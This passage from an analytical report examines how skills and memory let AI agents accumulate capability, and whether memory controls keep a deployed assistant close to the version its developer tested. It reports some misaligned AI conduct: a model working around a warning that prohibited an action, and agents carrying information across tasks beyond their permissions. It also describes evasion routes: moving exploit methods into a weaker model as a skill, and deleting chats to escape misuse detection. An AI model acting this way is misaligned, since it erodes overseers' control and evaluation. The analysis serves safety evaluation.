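Li and colleagues tested skills written by people. They ran 87 tasks on each of 18 combinations of a model and an agent program, with and without the relevant skills. A skill could explain how to handle a class of problems but could not contain the answer to a test task.

The average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. On the nine tasks in finance and economics, the average rose from 19.1% to 33.3%. The effect on individual tasks could be much larger. In one cybersecurity task, the success rate for detecting an intrusion rose from zero to 81.5%.

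The average probably overstates the benefit for ordinary work, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and people had chosen the right skills for each task in advance. The extra text might also have helped for reasons unrelated to its instructions, since the researchers did not test irrelevant text of the same length. Scores from different studies on this benchmark are hard to compare because its tasks have changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), for example, uses 87 tasks, only 79 of which were among the 86 in an earlier version.

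Skills with compact or standard-length instructions raised success by about 20 points, while those with exhaustive documentation raised it by less than one. The bookkeeper's four-step file would therefore probably help more than a full accounting manual.

On three combinations, agents that wrote their own skills before starting each task scored 8 to 12 points lower than they did without skills. In some cases, the agent never opened the skills, and in others it followed instructions that were confidently worded but wrong. Writing the skills also took effort away from the task. These agents wrote instructions before trying the work, whereas the agents in *ReasoningBank* drew their lessons from completed attempts. The bookkeeper's routine has a further advantage, because a person who knew the right result corrected it over several months.

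### Rules and records

A store can hold records of past attempts, rules the agent has inferred from them, or both. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) compared these options in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, using three open-weight models. The agents built their stores over ten rounds of training tasks. The researchers then froze the stores and tested the agents on separate tasks, which comes close to the measure of accumulated capability described above.

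The tests involved household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments in simulated environments. Agents with records of past attempts beat agents without a memory store in all nine combinations of model and environment, by 4.7 to 23.3 points. Agents with only inferred rules also beat agents without a memory store in all nine, but in seven they did worse than agents with records.

The best results usually came from a system that kept the records, wrote new guidance for each task, and then discarded it. With the model Gemma 4, this system completed 97.3% of household tasks, compared with 72.7% without any stored experience. If this carries over to other work, the bookkeeper's old chats may be more useful than a summary of them, provided the assistant can find the right one.

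### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

The conference paper *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang et al., 2026) introduces tasks whose later parts depend on earlier ones. An agent might buy a television in one session and have to choose a stand to fit it in a later one. Other tasks involve planning a group trip, searching the web under a growing list of conditions, or working through the steps of a proof.

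A small OpenAI model fully solved an average of 16% of tasks when it received the whole history, and between 12% and 20% when it used one of nine memory and retrieval systems. Success rates for group travel planning were at or near zero with every method.

Retrieval helped most in the web searches, where the histories were longest. The success rate there was 6% with the full history and 28% with a simple keyword search of past sessions. In shopping, the memory systems did no better than the full history. They were also slower, taking 99 to 133 seconds for each part of a task, compared with 74 for the same model with the full history.

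These results use the full history as the baseline, not an empty store, so they do not measure accumulated capability. Without information from earlier sessions, an agent would fail many later parts because it would not know, for example, which television it had bought. He and colleagues measured how well agents use such facts when they act. This is harder than answering questions about them, and agents with near-perfect scores on an older recall test did poorly here.

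Stored experience also can't make up for a model that is too weak for the task. *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated the travel tasks with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and every memory method scored between 2.6% and 4.0% in partial credit.

### Which experiences to keep

An agent's later behavior depends heavily on which experiences it stores. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that answered questions about health records, planned a car's path, and identified network attacks. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o-mini. Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples and then followed a different rule for adding or deleting its own attempts:

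| What the agent keeps | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that an automatic check approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| Matching attempts, minus those that prove unhelpful | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

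Agents that stored every new experience performed worse than agents that stored no new ones. This happened because the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output, a pattern Xiong and colleagues call experience following. It helps when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the error, store the result, and copy it again later.

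Deleting records that agents had retrieved several times with poor results (last row) improved performance in all three cases. A stricter version, which also deleted records the agent rarely used, cut the health agent's store from about 1,000 records to 248 and still reached 42.9%. But deletion needs a reliable way to identify unhelpful records. When the automatic check chose them, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

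All of these agents had some stored experience, so the table shows how much it matters whether memory is managed well or badly, not how much memory contributes in total. The strict check also relied on known correct answers, which an assistant rarely has. A bookkeeper who reviews each ledger could do a similar job by deleting chats in which the matching went wrong.

### How stored text makes results worse

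An error in memory can persist after the entry that introduced it is gone. Wang and colleagues describe a cycle in which a faulty rule shapes an agent's actions, the agent stores a record of those actions, and it later infers the same rule from the record. They found links between old and new rules that are consistent with this cycle but do not prove that it happened. In one of their comparisons, the rule-learning method ExpeL reduced a model's success rate on household tasks from 29.3% to 7.2%.

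Unreliable feedback is another source of bad entries. On a test of labeling terms in financial documents, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% without ACE. ACE raised the score to 76.7% when it could learn from the correct answers, but lowered it to 67.3% when it couldn't. On a second financial test, which required calculations, ACE improved the score even without the answers. A bookkeeping agent has some useful feedback, since a wrong match often leaves an amount unmatched at the end.

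When a model repeatedly summarizes its stored notes, it can lose useful information in a single step. Zhang and colleagues observed a model that rewrote all its notes after each task. After 60 steps, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes.

Correct text can also lower performance if it does not suit the task. In *SkillsBench*, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower success rates with skills, by up to 7.4 points. Some skills prescribed a much heavier procedure than the task needed, and others replaced a method that already worked. Suzgun and colleagues found that irrelevant or poor examples sometimes confused GPT-4o on science questions.

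A procedure may also become outdated, as Ding and colleagues warn. If a supplier stopped combining its invoices into one direct debit, the grouping step could turn correct matches into wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell as histories grew, which suggests that such problems become more common with long use.

Some of this damage is reversible. In *Magnolia*, correcting an error in the memory store also corrected the agent's later behavior, with no change to the model.

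### What applies to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

No published test appears to compare ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini with and without its built-in memory on new tasks, though several recent studies come close. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tests GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash with each of three memory systems and with no memory. The models are commercial, but the memory systems are separate products. Qin and colleagues include Claude Code among the systems in their benchmark, but use Qwen3.7-Plus to carry out the tasks.

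The evidence for skills is more direct, because Li and colleagues tested them in the companies' own coding agents. With skills, the success rate rose from 43.0% to 61.2% in Claude Code with Opus 4.7, from 46.8% to 66.5% in Codex with GPT-5.5, and from 36.0% to 60.8% in Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone who uploads a well-written skill to one of these products can reasonably expect better results on difficult work. These figures do not apply to memories an assistant writes from ordinary chats.

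Dong and colleagues plan to test skills and memory together in Claude Code, Codex and two other agent programs, with 11 current models. The runs were still in progress in November 2026, and the benchmark had only four tasks, all in materials science and biology. With memory on, agents may use records of successful attempts. If those records include the task being tested, a higher score could partly reflect copying.

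The research agents probably gain more from stored experience than consumer assistants do, partly because they store methods and past attempts, while consumer memory mostly holds facts and preferences. About half of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues examined described the user's state of mind. The agents also worked through long series of similar tasks, so one good lesson could help dozens of times. By contrast, the bookkeeper matches these invoices only once a month and may ask about dinner or a holiday in between.

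Consumer assistants have an advantage over agents that judge their own work because users correct them. A bookkeeper, for example, can explain exactly why a match is wrong. If the assistant stores that correction accurately and retrieves it the next month, it may gain more from a few chats than a research agent does from many more unsupervised attempts.

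## Whether the controls limit accumulated capability

Ordinary memory controls do not ensure that a released assistant stays about as capable as the version its developer tested, so a developer cannot rely on them to argue that tests on a fresh account are still valid months later. Users can avoid memory with a temporary chat, old chats expire, and a reset empties the store, but each control covers only part of what an assistant stores. Users also usually decide whether to use the controls, and they may want a more capable assistant. Workspace owners and providers can keep the assistant much closer to the tested version by requiring it to start with empty memory, though they cannot stop someone from pasting in old notes.

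### How large a gain the argument can tolerate

Suppose that an assistant with empty stores succeeds at a dangerous task at a rate of S(empty), and that the developer would stop claiming inability at a rate of T. Accumulated capability, C, adds to the tested rate, so the claim holds only if

C < T − S(empty)

If the assistant succeeded in 10% of test attempts and the threshold is 25%, stored material can add almost 15 percentage points before the claim fails. In many controlled tests, stored experience added between 5 and 20 points, so this margin may be too small. Most of those tests measured ordinary work, so the gain on a dangerous task could be larger or smaller.

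The reasoning behind the claim starts with agents that forget everything between tasks. Ding and colleagues explain that the designer of such an agent only has to check that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorized. Those checks are not enough for an agent with memory, because a record from months ago can affect what it does next. They list five properties that an agent with memory should preserve, such as deleting derived copies along with the original and tracking where each record came from. An agent that resets after every task has all five automatically because it keeps no records.

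### Five requirements for a control

To keep an assistant close to that state, a control has to meet five requirements:

- It covers every live store, including skills, files and searchable chats as well as memory.
- It applies without the user's cooperation.
- It takes effect before the gain matters. A reset in December does not undo harm in October.
- It prevents deleted material from returning from a surviving source.
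- Someone other than the user can check that it worked.

The table applies these requirements to the four main kinds of control.

| Control | Covers every live store | Applies without the user | Takes effect in time | Prevents return | Can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary chat | Nearly, but only for that chat | No | Yes, except for what builds up in a long chat | No | Mostly by the user |
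| Off switch | No | In some workspaces | If memory is off from the start | No | Partly |
| Reset | No | In some workspaces | Only if someone resets early enough | No | Partly |
| Automatic expiry | No | By default in Gemini; by policy in some workspaces | Depends on the window | No | Partly |

Of the controls, temporary chats cover the most accumulated capability. In ChatGPT's Unpersonalized mode, the bookkeeper starts with little more than the model. But the bookkeeper has to choose this mode each time, and a developer cannot assume that a user will choose the less capable version. The invoice routine is also still there in the next regular chat.

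Turning memory off or resetting it leaves skills and many files in place. A reset also comes after the assistant has been able to use the material. The FORGETMENOT audit found some leakage from all five assistants after a complete deletion.

Even a cooperative user will find it difficult to check what ChatGPT remembers, because its memory summary is incomplete. A memory entry can also affect an assistant's work without producing a visible error. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling a research tool to fetch only peer-reviewed work. For months, the tool left out useful preprints and reports from AI companies. Illingworth found the rule only by reading the memory file, and says that asking the tool about its rules would not have revealed it.

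A Claude workspace owner can see somewhat more through the organization's data exports. But an export shows only what was in memory on the day it was made, and Claude does not log members' edits, so the owner could miss a procedure that a member added and deleted between two exports.

Research offers limited help with these problems. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that the works focus more on storing and retrieving material than on governing, recovering or deleting it.

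### How much expiry leaves in place

Automatic expiry is the only one of these controls that puts a number on what can remain. Suppose an assistant stores r useful lessons a day and deletes each one after W days. It can then hold only lessons from the past W days, so the number of lessons, N, has an upper limit:

N ≤ rW

An assistant that saves two lessons a day would have at most 182 with a 91-day window and about 1,100 with Gemini's default of 18 months. With no expiry, it would have 2,190 after three years, and the number would keep growing.

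This limit fails if the assistant rewrites lessons before they expire. Suppose there is a chance q that, by the end of a lesson's window, a background process has copied it into a summary with a new date. The copy lasts for another window, after which the process may copy it again. On average, a lesson lasts for 1 + q + q² + … windows, which adds up to 1/(1 − q). The average number of lessons therefore settles at

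N = rW / (1 − q)

With two new lessons a day, this gives the following approximate numbers:

| Chance of renewal | 30-day window | 91-day window | 18-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 182 | 1,100 |
| 50% | 120 | 364 | 2,200 |
| 90% | 600 | 1,820 | 11,000 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The chances are illustrative, but OpenAI's background process for ChatGPT's memory, called dreaming, could renew lessons in this way. If a workspace deletes chats after 90 days but dreaming carries their lessons forward in its synthesis, ChatGPT can still use those lessons after the chats are gone. In Claude, topic files simply remain when the chats they were based on expire.

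Ordinary use can renew a lesson too. Suppose the bookkeeper matches invoices on the first of every month, and each chat repeats the steps. With a 91-day window, the March chat has expired by June 1, but the April and May chats still contain the routine. The routine will last as long as the bookkeeper repeats it more than once per window. But the same window would remove a procedure for the annual accounts, which the bookkeeper needs only once a year. Gemini's 18-month default would keep both.

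Expiry tends to remove the lessons that people use least, and losing those may not make the assistant less capable. Xiong and colleagues removed about three-quarters of one agent's records, including rarely used ones, without reducing its accuracy.

The number of lessons is also a poor measure of what they contribute. Most of GPT-4o's improvement in the Game of 24 tests came from one short program. Illingworth cites a November 2026 report by Anthropic in which two AI models played the video game Pokémon Red. One kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine files and won four. Because the models were different, this does not show that keeping fewer files improved play. But a limit of 182 files would have affected only the model that won one badge.

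Even a short expiry window may be too long, because Claude can use a new topic file in the next conversation. If someone worked out a harmful procedure in a week and the file expired after 30 days, they would still have about three weeks to use it.

### What a workspace owner can impose

The case that the controls limit accumulated capability is strongest in company workspaces, where employees cannot undo the owner's choices. A Claude Enterprise owner can turn memory off for everyone and set chats to expire after 30 days without activity. Anthropic says Claude cannot search past chats at all if the organization manages its own encryption keys, because the content of those chats is encrypted. Companies presumably adopt such keys for security, but the keys also prevent Claude from drawing on past chats, which would survive a memory reset.

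With these settings, Claude starts each conversation with little beyond the model, any standing instructions and whatever the employee supplies. The owner would still have to deal with skills and project files separately. If they did, the assistant would be close to the one an evaluator tests in a fresh account, and the employee's wishes would make little difference.

An administrator's limits work because the owner and the employee are different people. On a personal account, only the provider can impose such limits. If a small firm's owner is also its only bookkeeper, the administrator's control is just another user setting.

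### ChatGPT agent's launch without memory

Providers can start every user without memory by leaving the feature out of a product. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and read connected sources such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for the launch, states that memory would be off at first and that the company might revisit the decision. The restriction met two requirements that most settings fail, because it applied from the first day and did not depend on any user's choice.

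OpenAI said it left memory out of the agent for security, because a prompt injection might make the agent send a user's remembered details to an attacker. The system card lists the absence of memory only as a defense against such attacks, not among the measures against users who ask for harmful help.

The card's test results fit that explanation. In one set of attacks, the agent resisted attempts to extract data already in the conversation 78% of the time, but only 67% of the time when it would have had to fetch the data. Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, scored 80% and 75% on the same tests when it ran on the o3 model. With memory off, there was less private information for an attack to fetch.

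OpenAI also did not use the decision to help argue that the agent was unable to assist with biological weapons. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It nevertheless treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry and put in place the extra safeguards its policies call for at that level.

Leaving out memory limited what the agent could accumulate, whatever the reason. But the agent could still read Google Drive, so a bookkeeper could have kept the invoice routine in a document there and asked the agent to follow it every month.

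A company may drop a limit it adopted for security once security improves. In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents with their own cloud computers that handle recurring work and follow up on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model behind dots, describes a test in which they received 16,600 simulated attack emails across 100 long runs. None of the attacks succeeded by the test's scoring. Human testers did find weaknesses, but most took considerable effort to exploit.

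These results largely address the concern that kept memory out of the 2025 agent. They do not show how much more an agent might be able to do after a year of stored work, because that question was not part of the earlier decision.

### Content exclusions

Providers also decide what memory may contain. Claude's rule against saving details such as financial account numbers applies before anything is stored, and users cannot turn it off.

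However, a list of steps for breaking into a company's network may contain none of these details. Anthropic's ban on storing material that violates its usage policy is more relevant, but a user could keep the steps in a document and attach it to each new chat.

Anthropic says it applies safeguards to memory and conducts evaluations "to help keep users safe". It does not say whether these evaluations measure how memory changes what Claude can do.

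### What the user can put back

Leaving privacy controls to users makes sense because they benefit from protecting their own information. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack, however, wants the assistant to keep what it has stored. They can leave memory on, save their best procedure as a skill, and never reset anything. In Gemini, they can also switch off automatic deletion.

User-held controls are more useful against accidents. In the study by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, a programming assistant followed an old note and exposed login credentials. The owner of those credentials would have good reason to delete the note if they knew about it.

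Restoring memory after a reset takes very little work. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes Google's demonstration of the tool for moving memories into Gemini. The user copies a prompt from Gemini into another assistant, pastes that assistant's account of what it remembers into Gemini, and clicks "Add memory". Anyone who saved that text could paste it in again after resetting both assistants.

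A user can keep notes in a text file and paste them into a session, and no memory setting can prevent this. An evaluator should therefore assume that a determined attacker has good notes, even if the product has no memory. The lack of memory in a product like ChatGPT agent is weak evidence that an attacker could not use it over many sessions.

Memory controls can still limit accumulated capability for people who wouldn't keep careful notes, and for agents that work for weeks with nobody there to paste anything in. Built-in memory collects lessons from earlier tasks and retrieves the relevant ones when needed. Without it, someone has to do that work by hand, which casual users often won't do.

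### The conflict with misuse detection

Controls that limit memory can also hide misuse. OpenAI notes in a statement on community safety that some misuse becomes clear only as a pattern across conversations. A provider that deletes chats quickly, or never connects them, may miss that pattern.

Suppose someone plans an attack over 26 weekly sessions and deletes each chat as soon as it ends. If the provider keeps deleted chats for 30 days, an investigator can see at most five sessions at once. With a 72-hour limit, like the one for Gemini's temporary chats, the investigator can see only one. The attacker can paste the notes from each session into the next and lose nothing, so in this case keeping the chats separate restricts the investigator more than it restricts the assistant.

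Using several accounts has a similar effect. The attacker gives up some convenience, but a provider that reviews accounts separately may see only fragments of the plan.

A provider can partly avoid this conflict by keeping copies that investigators can use but the assistant never reads. For example, it could clear the live store after 30 days and keep a separate copy for a year. The assistant would lose the old lessons, but an investigator could still trace how someone had developed them.

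Anthropic already does something like this on a small scale. On Team and Enterprise plans, it keeps incognito chats out of memory but retains them for at least 30 days for safety.

Keeping copies for a year weakens users' privacy. A data breach could expose much more, and a court could order the provider to preserve the copies for longer, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. Storing the copies in systems that the customer controls, as Anthropic has begun to do for businesses, reduces the provider's access to them. Providers could also keep short warnings instead of whole conversations, though OpenAI's safety summaries covered only a few kinds of harm in May 2026.

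No single retention window is best for limiting capability, detecting slow misuse and protecting privacy. Using one window to limit capability and another to detect misuse would help with those two goals, but users would give up more privacy the longer the second window was.

### Memory in OpenAI's safety tests

If the controls cannot keep an assistant close to its tested state, the developer can test it with its memory stores full. The appendix on dots in the GPT-6 Astra card shows some progress toward this. OpenAI repeated several tests of the model's behavior with simulated deadlines ranging from four minutes to one year, and gave the model a clock and a way to wait.

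In one OpenAI test, a longer deadline made little difference to how often the model tried to get around a warning that prohibited an action. It did so in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute deadline and 15.0% with a one-year deadline. OpenAI cautions that the one-year setting was less similar to the model's training, and that the model spent less simulated time on its tasks.

However, a model that has a year to finish a task has not necessarily collected a year of notes.

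Another test comes closer to accumulated use by having a dot complete an initial task, five or ten related tasks, and then a final one, all in the same environment. The dot's permissions often changed between tasks without the user saying so. OpenAI found no severe violations. Moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of samples with ten.

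Longer sequences also give a dot more chances to make a mistake. If every task carried the same independent risk, p, the chance of at least one violation in n tasks would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A violation occurred in 8.6% of the seven-task sequences, which implies a risk of about 1.3% per task. At that risk, about 14% of the twelve-task sequences would contain a violation, but OpenAI observed 19.7%. Earlier tasks may therefore have made later ones riskier, although this calculation assumes that a violation could occur at any point in the sequence and that the tasks were equally difficult.

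This test measures whether dots stay within their permissions, not whether they gain new abilities. The appendix reports no separate biological or cyber capability results for dots and relies on the tests of the underlying model.

This omission matters less in cybersecurity, because OpenAI already treats GPT-6 Astra as having Critical capability, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore cannot argue that the model lacks the capability, and a test with memory would not change that, though it might show that the agent needs stronger safeguards.

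In biology, however, the model scored below OpenAI's Critical thresholds. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 on a test that involved predictions about a virus's protein shell, and 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 on a test of predicting protein function. Notes from earlier attempts might raise such scores, but the size of the increase can't be inferred from the gains other researchers measured on ordinary tasks. To measure it, OpenAI would have to run the same tests with the notes present.

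The notes can come from a model other than the one being tested. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family, below the Critical level for cybersecurity. On a set of recently disclosed flaws, Sol's best success rate at developing working attacks was 5.5%, while Astra's was 31.5%. A user might ask Astra to write down its methods, then give them to Sol as a skill. Astra's safeguards are meant to block such requests, but if one got through, testing Sol with empty stores would not show how much the skill helped.

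Developers already make comparisons of this kind for harmless tasks. According to the newsletter Natural20, Anthropic found that file-based memory improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game *Slay the Spire*. The same approach could work for dangerous capabilities, with a few more conditions.

### What a test with memory would need

An evaluator could run each dangerous-capability test with three versions of the store: one empty, one containing several months of ordinary work, and one filled by a red team with the most useful notes, skills and files it could produce. The difference in results between the empty store and the red team's store would show how much a determined user might gain. Results with the store of ordinary work would help show whether a gain could arise without anyone trying to produce it. As with ordinary tasks, the runs would have to differ only in the store, and the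 store could not contain the answers.

Enforced limits would make this test easier. If a provider deleted every lesson after 30 days and prevented renewal, the red team would have to simulate only 30 days of built-in memory. If lessons could last indefinitely, it would have to guess how much an assistant might accumulate over several years. Either way, it would also need to test pasted notes, because no expiry setting covers them.

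If a testing rule in a company's safety framework or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI only required realistic tools, a developer could still test the model with an empty store. A clearer rule would name memory, skills and saved files, and would require a new test when a product gained a new kind of store.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent describes tests that used extra training, different software around the model, and different prompts to bring out dangerous abilities. OpenAI called the results a lower bound because longer runs or other software might reveal more. The same caution could apply to memory, but it is too general to show how much several months of stored work would raise the scores.
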